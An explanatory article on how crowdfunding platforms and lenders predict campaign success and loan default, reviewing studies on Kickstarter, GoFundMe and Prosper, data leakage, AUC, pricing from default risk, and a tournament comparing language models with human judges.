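# Predicting Crowdfunding Success and Loan Repayment, and Algorithmic Bias on Funding Platforms

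## What do funding platforms decide, and where do predictions enter?

Crowdfunding means raising money from many people, usually through a website that connects them with whoever needs it. People use it to finish a film, cover a hospital bill, fund a company or pay off a credit card. The platform, which is the company or charity that runs the website, sets the rules and handles the payments. Platforms and the researchers who study them also use statistical models to forecast the outcome of a request. A success prediction estimates, usually before or at launch, whether a campaign will reach its goal or how much it will raise. A risk model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. These forecasts can affect who gets money and at what price, and they can differ by race, gender or place of residence even when nobody enters that information. Researchers call this algorithmic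 bias.

### Types of platform

Platforms differ mainly in what contributors get back. On a reward platform, contributors, or "backers", get a product. Kickstarter, which opened in 2009, is the best-known. A creator posts a project with a funding goal and a deadline, and offers backers the album, board game or gadget in return for their pledges. *Everyone Steps Back?* (Bai, Kerr and colleagues, 2024) describes these promises as nonbinding, so a backer can pay and receive nothing. Funding is all-or-nothing, so a campaign that ends below its goal gets no money and its backers pay nothing. According to Kickstarter's *Stats*, people had pledged $7.96 billion to 624,712 projects by April 2024, and 41% of the finished projects had reached their goal. Successful projects drew $706 million in pledges in 2024, according to Kickstarter's *The Creative Download*. By January 2026 the site had 25 million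 backers and 292,730 funded projects, according to figures that the reference publisher EBSCO attributes to Kickstarter.

GoFundMe is a donation platform. People use it to ask for help with medical bills, funerals or the aftermath of a fire. Donors get nothing in return, and the organiser keeps the money raised even if the campaign misses its goal.

On an equity platform, contributors buy a financial stake in a company. For example, BackerKit, which sells tools to people who run crowdfunding campaigns, raised more than $3 million from thousands of investors through the platform Wefunder, according to its *2025 in Crowdfunding*.

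Marketplace lenders such as Prosper, LendingClub and Upstart arrange personal loans, which investors or banks fund in return for interest. Microlending platforms arrange much smaller loans, often for people whom banks do not serve. The largest is Kiva, an American nonprofit whose lenders earn no interest and can lend as little as $25. Local organisations find the borrowers and help them apply. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Kiva's 2.1 million lenders had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million people in 79 countries, with a repayment rate of 96.4%.

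### A Kickstarter campaign, from draft to payout

Suppose a cartoonist wants $8,000 to print a graphic novel. She drafts a page with images, a description and a list of rewards, chooses a deadline (30 days is the most common length, 60 the longest) and submits the draft to Kickstarter for review. The platform can use a prediction at this stage to decide whether to admit the project. According to Kickstarter's *How do I prepare to launch my project?*, an algorithm uses thousands of data points, such as the category, the goal, the rewards and whether the creator has launched before, to compare the draft with how the company handled similar projects. This comparison doesn't estimate whether the novel will raise $8,000. If the draft passes, the cartoonist can launch at once. If not, the company's Trust & Safety team reads it, which takes up to three business days, or longer if she has to revise.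 The team also reviews every design or technology project, whatever the algorithm's result.

According to Kickstarter's *Why review projects at all?*, the company continues to check for fraud after launch, using user reports and algorithmic scans. Under its all-or-nothing rule, Kickstarter charges backers only after the funding period ends, and only if the campaign has met its goal, so staff have some time to investigate complaints before any money moves.

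Ranking then determines how many people see the graphic novel. Kickstarter's staff select some projects by hand, about 10% in the sample Bai and colleagues studied. The homepage's "Recommended for you" section reflects each visitor's searches, browsing and earlier pledges, according to Kickstarter's *How can my project get featured*. The default search order mixes staff choices with popular projects. Indiegogo, a rival platform, also uses what it calls "AI-based algorithms" to show each visitor a different selection, and Kiva recommends loans to its lenders similarly. These recommendation systems all need some estimate of what a particular visitor will want to fund.

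Predictions could also reach the cartoonist as advice. A success model could score her draft with goals of $8,000 and $5,000, and she could use the scores to choose between them. Kickstarter itself offers simpler help, such as a free video course and Open Calls, which invite creators to launch projects. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) reports a success rate of close to 80% for that year's Open Calls, about double the site's long-run figure. The calls drew nearly 700 first-time creators and 800 returning ones. This is weak evidence that the help works, because people who answer such a call may already be better prepared than average.

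Platform staff also make predictions. Kickstarter's *Culture Fund* is giving away $1 million in 2026 through pledges of at least $1,000 to projects in the arts, fashion, film and music. Under the fund's rules, staff choose the projects partly for their "Kickstarter Potential", using their own judgment to predict which will succeed.

The last decision is each backer's choice of whether to pledge. She has to predict whether the cartoonist will deliver the book, but has little need to predict whether the graphic novel will reach its goal, since a pledge to a failed campaign costs nothing. A campaign needs enough people to make a favourable prediction. Bai and colleagues found that 5% of projects with ten or fewer backers succeeded, against 58% of those with 11 to 20 and 86% of those with more. Of the 364,448 failed projects in Kickstarter's count of April 2024, 81% never raised more than a fifth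 of their goal. Among all projects that raised more than a fifth, 79% succeeded.

If the cartoonist raises $8,000, she receives the money two to three weeks after the campaign closes, but if she raises only $7,900, she gets nothing. The largest campaign in Kickstarter's history, for the eufyMake printer, raised $46.7 million in 2025 (Kavin, 2026, *Kickstarter Was in Decline. Then It Had Its Biggest Year Ever*). Kickstarter has traditionally earned its income by taking a cut of the money that backers spend. It gets no cut from a campaign that falls short, so it has a commercial reason to show visitors campaigns that are likely to succeed.

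### A personal loan, from application to last payment

A loan passes through most of the same points, but pricing matters far more. *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (Fu, Huang and Singh, 2020) studies loan requests on Prosper from March 2007 to October 2008, when the platform did little screening and left pricing to lenders. Borrowers named the amount they wanted and the highest interest rate they would accept. Lenders could see a borrower's city, occupation, employment status, debt-to-income ratio, home ownership, recent credit inquiries and credit score range, but not the exact score. Each lender then offered at least $50 and named the lowest rate they would accept.

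The rate started at the highest the borrower would accept. Say she asked for $1,000 at no more than 22%, and two lenders filled the loan, one offering $600 at 20% and the other $400 at 18%. If a third lender then offered $400 at 16%, the rate could fall below her ceiling, and the lender who wanted 20% would fund only $200 of the loan. Each lender predicted the risk for himself, and the final rate reflected their combined judgment of the borrower.

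Fu and colleagues point out a flaw in this arrangement. If a lender overestimated a borrower's risk and asked for too high a rate, other lenders could correct the mistake by underbidding him. But if he underestimated the risk and offered too low a rate, nobody could bid it back up, so the mistake stayed in the price.

Prosper closed to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and reopened in July 2009. It then refused borrowers below a minimum credit score, so a prediction of repayment helped determine who could borrow. In December 2010 it ended its auctions. Since then, Prosper has estimated each applicant's credit risk and set the interest rate itself, and investors decide only whether to fund the loan on those terms.

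A simplified loan shows how a lender can use an estimate of default risk to set an interest rate. If the loan is due in a single payment after a year and a borrower who defaults pays nothing, the lender breaks even on average when the rate *r* satisfies (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, where *p* is the probability of default. A borrower with a 10% chance of default must then pay about 11%, and one with a 20% chance must pay 25%. Real lenders add a profit and the cost of their own funds, and they recover part of some bad loans, but an error in *p* still affects what the borrower pays or what the lender loses.

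Who loses depends on who holds the loan:

| Arrangement | Who sets the interest rate | Who bears the loss on a default |
|---|---|---|
| Prosper, auctions | Lenders, by bidding under the borrower's ceiling | The lenders who won the auction |
| Prosper, since December 2010 | Prosper | The investors who funded the loan |
| LendingClub | LendingClub, which owns a bank | Its bank, on loans it keeps; the buyers, on loans it sells |
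| Upstart | A partner bank or credit union, with Upstart's model | Whoever holds the loan: the bank or credit union, an outside investor, or Upstart |
| Kiva | The local lending organisation | Mainly Kiva's lenders |

When Prosper replaced its auction with platform pricing, it took over setting the price of loans, but investors still bore the losses. In the auction, lenders who misjudged a borrower lost money through their own mistake. Under platform pricing, Prosper estimates the risk and collects fees for arranging and servicing the loan, while investors bear the risk that the estimate is wrong. Bad estimates hurt Prosper only indirectly, because investors who keep losing money will stop investing.

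In the auction data, the average funded loan was $6,541 over 36 months at 18%, with a monthly payment of $234. A borrower who makes every payment pays $8,424, so the lenders together earn $1,883. If the borrower stops after twelve payments and the lenders recover nothing more, they lose $3,733, about as much as they earn on two fully repaid loans. Of the 19,529 loans that Fu and colleagues could match to an outcome, 6,243 (32%) ended in default. Screening was light in that period and the loans ran through a deep recession, so this rate is no guide to Prosper's loans today.

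### How a model makes a prediction

A model's inputs are called features. For a loan, they include income, debts and credit history; for a campaign, they include the category, the goal and the length of the description. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "repaid" or "funded". Developers fit the model on a training set of past cases with known labels, then check it on a test set of cases not used in the fitting, because a model could score well on its training cases just by memorising them. Bai and colleagues followed this procedure on Kickstarter, training a model on projects from 2009 to 2012 and using it to predict success for projects from 2013 to 2021. Splitting the data by date is a stricter check than splitting it at random because it resembles the real task, in which the future may differ from the past.

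A feature also has to be available at prediction time. The number of backers strongly predicts whether a campaign will succeed, but nobody knows it on launch day.

What comes out is a score, often a probability. Suppose a risk model scores five past loans in a test set:

| Loan | Predicted probability of default | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Defaulted |
| B | 30% | Repaid |
| C | 20% | Defaulted |
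| D | 10% | Repaid |
| E | 5% | Repaid |

A lender turns scores into decisions by picking a cut-off. If it refuses everyone above 25%, it avoids A's default but loses B, a good customer, and still lends to C, who defaults. A cut-off of 15% avoids both defaults but still loses B. No cut-off perfectly separates borrowers who repay from those who default, because B repaid and has a higher score than C.

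AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases, whatever the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A positive case is one with the outcome the model is meant to predict, which in this example is default. Pairing each of the two defaults (A and C) with each of the three repaid loans (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores above B, D and E, while C scores above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

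AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83. This may not matter to a platform that only wants to sort a list, but a lender who prices loans with the halved scores will charge every borrower too little.

### Predicting the crowd and predicting the borrower

Success models and risk models can use the same software and even some of the same features, but success models predict whether the crowd will fund a request, while risk models predict whether the borrower will repay.

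A low success score therefore means people are unlikely to give enough money. It does not mean that the graphic novel is bad or that the cartoonist would fail to print it, and on GoFundMe it would not measure how badly a patient needs the operation. If backers tend to pass over a group of creators, an accurate success model will give that group lower scores for equally good projects. A platform that ranked projects by score would then show those creators to fewer visitors and help cause the failures it predicted.

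A risk model's label comes from the borrower's own payments, so lenders can check its forecasts against actual repayment, but only for loans that were made. On Prosper, the crowd funded 20,668 of 247,443 requests, about 8%, and no one can observe whether the other borrowers would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem. Kickstarter has a milder version, because every project that launches and runs to its deadline ends as funded or not. The missing outcomes are those of projects that never got through review.

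Repayment also depends partly on the lender's terms. In the Prosper data, loans that ended in default had an average interest rate of 20.7%, against 16.4% for loans that borrowers paid off. Most of that gap probably reflects lenders correctly identifying riskier borrowers, but some of it could arise because higher rates make loans harder to repay. On a $6,541 loan over three years, the two rates come to monthly payments of about $246 and $231. A $15 difference will seldom decide whether someone defaults, but at steeper rates, or for a borrower with nothing to spare, charging more because a default is predicted can help cause it.

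## How well can a campaign's success be predicted?

Before anyone has pledged, a Kickstarter page already contains information a model can use to predict success, such as the category, the goal and whether there is a video. In 2013, Michael Greenberg and three colleagues turned 13,000 of these pages into 13 features each and trained classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes, to tell successes from failures. *What Contributes to a Crowdfunding Campaign's Success?* (Zhang, Lyu and Luo, 2020) reports that the best of these classifiers was right 68% of the time, 14 points above the baseline. A baseline is the score of a trivial rule, such as answering "failure" every time. The comparison matters because on a site where 70% of campaigns fail, that rule would be right 70% of the time and would beat a classifier with 68% accuracy.

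In *How to Succeed in Crowdfunding*, Tran, Dontham and colleagues (2016) also predicted campaign success, using 151,608 projects. They used 39 features and added the creator's history, such as how many projects the creator had backed and how often those had succeeded. Their best model reached 76.4% accuracy against a baseline of 54%, with an AUC of 0.838. Some of the gain over Greenberg's 68% may come from information that was not available at launch. They collected many of the pages after the campaigns had ended, and one input was the number of answers in the page's FAQ, which creators can add to while a campaign runs.

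### Before and after launch

Etter, Grossglauser and Thiran (2013), in *Launch Hard or Go Home!*, predicted success using data from after a campaign's launch. They followed 16,042 Kickstarter campaigns between September 2012 and May 2013 and recorded each one's total pledges about every 15 minutes. One of their models finds the 25 past campaigns whose pledges grew most like those of the current campaign and counts how many succeeded.

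Another model, a Markov chain, divides progress towards the goal into 30 levels and estimates how often campaigns move from one level to another at each time step. Suppose there were only three levels, nothing, half and full, and a campaign is at half with two steps to go. If 30% of past campaigns in that position reached full at the next step and the rest stayed at half, and 40% of those still at half reached full at the last step, the campaign's probability of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%.

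Both models were more than 85% accurate after 15% of a campaign's duration (four and a half days into a 30-day campaign) and more than 97% accurate in the last moments. Predicting success is harder in the first hours because there are few pledges, so Etter and colleagues added tweets about each campaign and data on which other projects its backers had supported. The combined model was more than 76% accurate about four hours after launch.

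Accuracies of 68%, 76% and 97% can't be read as progress, because a model that predicts after launch can use the pledges made so far. Near the deadline, it needs to do little more than compare the total pledged with the goal. Etter and colleagues used Greenberg's 68% as a baseline in their charts, but that figure came from different projects and from a model without pledge data. Tran and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same 11,675 projects at several points in their campaigns. Accuracy rose from 75.3% at launch to 83.6% after a tenth of the campaign, or three days into a 30-day campaign.

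A model that predicts success from early pledges may partly be measuring the size and wealth of the creator's own circle. Tran and colleagues found that about 15% of all the money arrived in the first 1% of a campaign's duration, and they suspect much of it came from family and friends.

### Inputs that give away the answer

Data leakage is the mistake of training a model on features that aren't available at prediction time. The clearest case is Mitra and Gilbert's *The Language that Gets People to Give*, a well-known study of the words on the pages of 45,810 finished Kickstarter projects. Always guessing "funded" gave an error of 48%. A model using 59 ordinary variables, such as the goal, the category and the presence of a video, had an error of 17%, and adding 20,391 common phrases cut it to 2.4%. Taken at face value, these results mean that a model can predict a campaign's outcome from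 its pitch with almost no errors.

Mitra and Gilbert, however, downloaded the pages in August 2012, after the campaigns had ended. Their variables included the number of updates and comments. In the data of Tran and colleagues, successful projects averaged 78 comments and failed ones 2.5. People who have already pledged write many of those comments, so a high comment count is partly a result of success.

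The phrases have the same problem. One of the strongest predictors of funding was "has pledged", and another was "we are fully", presumably from "we are fully funded". Mitra and Gilbert knew that creators edit their pages and tried to limit the problem by taking text only from the project's home page, but creators can edit that too. They also tested the model on projects held out of the training, but those pages contain the same clues. Their estimate that language accounts for 58.56% of the variance in funding is therefore probably much too high.

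Leakage also affects newer work on medical fundraising. Bhaumik (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Machine Learning for Success Analysis*, studied 4,990 GoFundMe campaigns for cancer patients that began in 2023 and counted a campaign as successful if it raised 70% of its goal. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o extracted features from each story, such as how much empathy the text showed, or whether the patient had lost income or was having chemotherapy. A manual check of 50 campaigns found errors in 6% to 8% of these features.

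The best model in the study was right about 80% of the time. A logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, scored 64% while predicting almost no successes, so the best model's gain over it was about 16 points. Bhaumik names the number of donors, the goal and the length of the campaign as critical predictors, but nobody knows the number of donors when a family posts its page. Accuracy was the same with the best three inputs as with all fifteen. The 80% figure doesn't show how well GPT-4o could predict success from the story alone.

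| Study | Campaigns | What the model used | Trivial rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | 13,000 on Kickstarter | Features of the page at launch | 54% | 68% |
| Tran and colleagues | 151,608 on Kickstarter | Page and creator's history, some of it possibly from after launch | 54% | 76% |
| Etter and colleagues | 16,042 on Kickstarter | Pledges, tweets and backers, four hours in | 52% | 76% |
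| Mitra and Gilbert | 45,810 on Kickstarter | Page, comments and updates after the end | 52% | 98% |
| Bhaumik | 4,990 on GoFundMe | Story, goal, length and number of donors | 64% | 80% |

### Pictures and faces

Researchers have also used neural networks to turn images into features. Blanchard, Noseworthy and colleagues (2022), in *Extraction of Visual Information to Predict Crowdfunding Success*, predicted how many dollars each of 16,439 Kickstarter technology projects would raise. They measured the colour, composition and sharpness of each project's title image, and used Google's image-recognition service to count the things it showed. These details improved the predictions only slightly. The number of images and videos on the page helped far more, influencing the predictions nearly as much as a 117-category dictionary applied to the text.

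A creator who takes twelve photographs has probably also prepared the rest of the campaign, so the number of photographs may reflect effort. Blanchard and colleagues also included whether Kickstarter's staff had featured the project, which the creator doesn't control. If a platform used such a model to decide what to feature, its own decisions would feed back into the forecast.

Zhang and colleagues studied 8,355 American GoFundMe campaigns, using Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, to estimate the gender, age, smile and attractiveness of people in the cover photos. They report that combining text and image features improved prediction significantly. They measured success by the money raised by 19 November 2019, when they collected the pages, so a campaign could count as a failure only because it had just begun.

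### Language models against managers and investors

Large language models add another source of leakage, because their training data may include a campaign's outcome. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided this by using campaigns that were still running. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter with goals of at least $10,000, all launched after the training cutoff of every model tested. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and posted them publicly before the results were known.

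All the judges read the same summaries of about 500 words per project, which GPT-5 wrote without the names, the goal or the money pledged so far. Each of 19 language models then compared the 30 projects two at a time, wrote a short analysis and picked the one it expected to raise more. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, in case that affected its choice, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each model's ranking sorted the projects by their number of wins out of 58.

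The human judges were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and Csaszar and colleagues pooled the answers into a single ranking in the same way. The investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, without software, while being filmed.

Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the money actually raised, calculated as 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual ranks. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. With 30 projects, a ranking is typically off by about six places per project at a correlation of 0.74, nine at 0.45, and twelve with random guessing.

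| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the best investor's share of correctly ranked pairs as roughly 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better. The 79% is the share of pairs in which the project predicted to raise more money did so, where guessing would score 50%. This is a different measure from the accuracies in the earlier table.

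The lead over the managers is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The managers' ranking rests on about 1,040 separate judgments, little more than one for each comparison, made by people who each saw six projects. None of the judges had the pictures and videos that real backers see, and this may have hurt the humans more.

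Seventeen of the 30 projects were apps, websites or other software, and 13 were physical products. Half of the software projects raised $282 or less, while half of the physical ones raised at least $21,821. A rule that ranks every physical product above every software project correctly orders 192 of the 221 pairs that contain one of each. With coin tosses for pairs of the same type, it would get about 69% of all pairs right, slightly more than the best investor. The rule was chosen with hindsight, but it does almost as well (67%) on the second set of projects that Csaszar and colleagues collected. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from general knowledge about Kickstarter that most of the human judges lacked or ignored, though the best model still did clearly better than the rule.

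Funding on Kickstarter is also very unequal, so Csaszar and colleagues compared the money raised by each judge's top five projects with the total raised by the actual top five. Several models' picks raised more than 83% of that total, the pooled managers' picks raised 85%, and the best investor's picks raised 50%. This score depends heavily on two projects, a finger-worn computer controller and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised $910,610, or 78% of the top five's total. Any judge who picked both therefore scored at least 78%.

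The replication tested only the language models, on 26 later projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 0.69. GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Csaszar and colleagues point out that the second set was harder to rank because 31% of its projects raised less than $100, so those projects differed little from one another. But a drop is also to be expected after picking the best of 19 models on just 30 projects. The models' rankings in the two rounds agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.54. It is fairly secure that strong language models can rank technology projects well, but the figure of 0.74 is probably somewhat too high.

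Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. It is hard to tell from the tournament whether these would do better, because general ability didn't consistently predict performance there. Anthropic's Claude models scored well on standard tests but came near the bottom of the language models. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, lower than Gemini alone.

### When the crowd changes its mind

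Etter et al., Mitra et al. and Tran et al. all tested their models on randomly chosen campaigns from the same period as the training data. Their accuracies therefore don't show how well the models would work if backers began to reward different things, and what backers reward on Kickstarter has changed markedly.

On 29 August 2023 the platform began requiring creators to disclose how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the rule took effect. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in all other projects from the change in AI-related ones over the same period. After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less and drew 23.9% fewer backers than they otherwise would have.

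The estimates also imply that AI-related projects raised about 25% more than comparable projects without AI before the rule, and about 25% less afterwards. A model trained on the earlier year would have predicted that AI-related projects would raise more after the rule, when they actually raised less.

The rule may not explain all of this. Wang and Liang identified about 5,300 AI-related projects by keywords, but only 1,220 campaigns in the sample made an explicit disclosure. A wave of weaker AI projects in the second year would also have lowered the average. Whatever the cause, a prediction model's forecasts go wrong. The mix of creators can change quickly too. Tran and colleagues report that a record 9,316 projects launched on Kickstarter in July 2014 and the success rate dropped sharply.

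### Advice for creators

Etter put his model on a public website that tracked live campaigns. According to *Using mathematics for predicting the chances of a Kickstarter project*, a news item from his university, EPFL, the model's accuracy reached nearly 84% after 36 hours. He hoped that creators who learned early that a campaign was going badly would still have time to change its title or start promoting it. Backers could use the forecast too, because, as Shemesh points out in *The Role of Soft Information in Crowdfunding*, a pledge to a failed campaign can mean passing over another project that would have gone ahead.

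Mitra and Gilbert proposed helping creators earlier, with a writing tool that would warn them when their wording drifted towards phrases typical of failed projects. In their data, "also receive two" was associated with success and "even a dollar" with failure. But a creator who can write "also receive two" has rewards to offer, and adding the phrase without a second reward would do little. Some other strong predictors, such as "cats" and "christina", are useless as advice.

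The same problem arises when a creator wants help choosing her goal, like the cartoonist deciding between $8,000 and $5,000. The model has learned only how projects with $5,000 goals usually do, and the people who set those goals may differ from her in other ways. Tran and colleagues also trained models to predict how much a project will raise, such as whether it will pass $5,000, which is closer to what she needs to know.

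Experiments support firmer advice because they change one thing at a time. In addition to analyzing Kickstarter data, Wang and Liang ran four online experiments in which people read different versions of a real AI disclosure. Specific and personal wording made readers more willing to pledge, while an overenthusiastic tone made them less willing. However, participants only stated their intentions and did not spend any money.

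A model's advice is also only as good as the model's accuracy for the person receiving it, and there is little research on how accuracy varies between groups. Etter and colleagues, Bhaumik, and Csaszar and colleagues each report accuracy for all creators together, not by race, gender or place. An overall accuracy of 76% could mean 78% for nine creators in ten and 58% for the rest. Bhaumik could have attempted a breakdown by race, because the features GPT-4o extracted from each story included the patient's inferred race or ethnicity. The tournament can't show how accuracy would vary on a real platform, because its summaries contained no names or photographs. A platform's model would have both, as would the backers whose choices it learns to predict.

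## How is loan repayment predicted, and do models beat the crowd?

The standard risk model in credit scoring is logistic regression. It gives each input a weight, adds everything up to a total *z*, and turns *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). In an invented example, the total starts at −2, then rises by 0.2 for each recent credit inquiry and by 1.5 times the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. A borrower with three inquiries and a ratio of 0.4 gets −2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = −0.8, or a 31% chance of default. Without the inquiries she would get −1.4, or 20%. The software chooses the weights that best fit past loans, so that loans that defaulted get high probabilities and the others get low ones.

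In this model, an inquiry adds 0.2 for every borrower. A decision tree is more flexible because it sorts borrowers by a series of questions, such as "more than three inquiries?" and then "ratio above 0.4?", and gives each final group its own value. One tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds up the values from many trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. Fu and colleagues used a boosting program called XGBoost on Prosper's loans.

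More flexible models don't always predict repayment better. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, trained logistic regression and boosted trees on loans that LendingClub issued in 2013 and 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015. With only 1,000 training loans, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.629 and boosted trees 0.591. With all 262,992, they were about level, at 0.681 and 0.678. These figures are low partly because the models did not get the borrower's credit score or LendingClub's own rating, and partly because LendingClub had already rejected the applicants it thought riskiest.

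### From a probability to an interest rate

The earlier formula for a break-even rate assumed a single payment after a year. Real borrowers pay monthly, and those who default have usually paid for a while first. Fu and colleagues calculate the break-even default risk for a $5,000 loan over 36 months at 16.2%, the middle rate in their data, with a monthly payment of $176. They discount later payments at 2.8% a year, roughly what a safe investment paid at the time. If the borrower makes every payment, the lender gains $1,080 in today's money. If the borrower stops after 12 payments, the average for defaulters in the data, the lender loses $2,916. The lender breaks even when the default risk *p* satisfies *p* × 2,916 = (1 − *p*) × 1,080, which gives *p* = 27%.

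The same calculation can set the loan's interest rate. At that discount rate, a dollar a month is worth $34.49 today if it is paid for 36 months and $11.82 if it stops after 12. The lender breaks even when the monthly payment *M* satisfies *M* × [(1 − *p*) × 34.49 + *p* × 11.82] = 5,000.

| Chance of default | Break-even payment | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $155 | 7.3% |
| 20% | $167 | 12.3% |
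| 30% | $181 | 17.9% |
| 50% | $216 | 31.3% |

A lender who mistakes a 30% risk for a 20% one charges 12.3% interest instead of 17.9% and loses about $378 per loan on average. Pricing therefore needs calibrated predictions as well as a good ranking of borrowers. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% default. Fu and colleagues checked this by sorting test loans into 100 groups by predicted risk, and the share that defaulted was close to the prediction throughout.

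Lenders add their costs and profit to the break-even rate, and they usually set rates by grade. LendingClub put borrowers in 35 sub-grades, from A1 to G5. Nearly all its rates fell between 6% and 25% in the data used in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025).

### The crowd against the credit score

On Prosper before 2009, the crowd did this pricing by auction. *Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) studied how well it did, using 17,212 loans made between February 2007 and October 2008. Lenders saw only which of seven bands a borrower's credit score fell in, most of them 40 points wide. The researchers had the exact score from the credit bureau Experian. They treated each loan's final interest rate as the crowd's prediction, since lenders should want more interest from a borrower they think riskier.

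The interest rates set by the crowd, a median of only 60 lenders per loan, predicted default with an AUC of 0.682, against 0.625 for the borrower's exact credit score. Given one loan that defaulted and one that was repaid, the crowd's rates would rank the two correctly about 68% of the time, and the credit score about 63%. Iyer and colleagues describe this as 45% greater accuracy because they compare each AUC with the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.182 is about 1.45 times 0.125.

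Lenders did this by using other information in the listing, not by guessing the missing score. The listing also gave recent delinquencies, debts, income and employment. A statistical model that used these and other standard financial data plus the exact score reached 0.710, better than the crowd. Lenders could also see the borrower's story, any photographs and endorsements from friends. Iyer and colleagues estimate that this softer information mattered relatively more for borrowers with low scores. Even so, the crowd's rates came closer to the model's accuracy for borrowers in the top three bands than for the rest.

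Iyer and colleagues also tested whether high interest rates cause default, which would make the crowd's predictions partly self-fulfilling. Borrowers just below the edge of a credit-score band have almost the same score as those just above it, but pay noticeably higher rates. If high rates caused many defaults, the borrowers just below the edge would default more often than the tiny difference in score implies. They found no evidence of this, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out up to two extra defaults per 100 loans when the rate rises from 16% to 20%.

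### The model against the crowd

Fu and colleagues tried to beat the crowd using less information than the lenders had. They trained an XGBoost model on 11,717 loans and tested it on another 7,812. The model used the loan amount and the borrower's financial details, but no text or photographs. They also left out the borrower's city and occupation, which can be proxies for race and gender, and the interest rate, which the crowd had set.

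The model reached an AUC of 0.741. The crowd's AUC was 0.678, almost the same as in Iyer's sample. Fu and colleagues measured the crowd's prediction by the risk premium, which is the loan's interest rate minus the rate on three-year US government debt.

A higher AUC does not by itself show that investors would have earned more. Researchers can't test this by letting the model choose from all the requests, because repayment is known only for funded loans (the selective labels problem). Letting the model reject bad loans from the funded ones is also an unfair comparison, because the crowd would get no chance to reject any.

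To compare the model with the crowd, Fu and colleagues first built two portfolios from the same funded loans, each with the same budget. They filled one with the loans that had the lowest predicted risk and the other with those that had the lowest risk premium, which stood in for the crowd's choices. They then compared the portfolios by internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the sum lent.

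| Money invested | Model's picks | Crowd's picks |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| $10 million | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| $20 million | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| $30 million | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| $40 million | 2.1% | −1.0% |
| $51.3 million (every test loan) | −2.3% | −2.3% |

The last row is the same for both because both end up with every loan. It also shows that the real crowd as a whole lost money.

One objection is that the model was trained on loans made later than some of those it predicted, data that no lender in 2007 could have had. When Fu and colleagues retrained it for each loan using only the previous 180 days of lending, it still outperformed the crowd. Another objection is that real lenders were not choosing loans for safety alone. People on Prosper may have knowingly taken riskier loans for higher interest, so comparing them only on how safe their loans were would make them look worse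 than they were.

Their second comparison deals with this by holding risk fixed. Suppose the lenders active in one month funded 80 of 100 similar requests, while more cautious lenders in another month funded 60 of 100. The model removes the riskiest of the 80 loans until the remaining portfolio has the same risk as the cautious lenders' 60. If this portfolio earns more, the model has improved on the cautious lenders' choices at a level of risk those lenders accepted. The outcome of every loan is known because the bolder lenders funded all 80.

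Risk here means the variance of the return, which for one loan is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the gap between the lender's gain and loss, where *p* is the chance of default. For the $5,000 loan above, that gap is $3,996, so a 20% chance of default gives a variance of about 2.6 million, or a standard deviation of about $1,600. Fu and colleagues grouped requests by size, credit grade, length of credit history and the highest rate the borrower would accept, then sorted the lenders within each group into five levels of risk. At the same variance, the model's trimmed portfolio earned more than the lenders' portfolio at each of the four lowest levels.

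This works only if bold and cautious lenders saw similar requests. Fu and colleagues found no sign that the recorded characteristics differed, but they couldn't check the photographs and stories. They also calculated variance as if borrowers defaulted independently. Many default together in a recession, so they probably underestimated the risk of all these portfolios. Still, the model did better in both comparisons, which have different weaknesses. This is fairly strong evidence that it would have chosen better than Prosper's crowd among the loans the crowd was willing to make.

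### Where the crowd went wrong

For loans with a predicted default risk below 30%, the crowd and the model largely agreed. Above that, the crowd barely distinguished between loans, and the average premium stayed between 15 and 20 percentage points as predicted risk rose from 30% to 80%. In the example above, a lender needs about 31% interest to break even on a loan with a 50% default risk, but a 20-point premium over a government rate of about 3% gives only about 23%.

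Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the auction's one-way bidding, which could lower a rate that was too high but not raise one that was too low. A rate can be too low by a larger margin when the borrower is riskier. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the platform with one that used a different auction.

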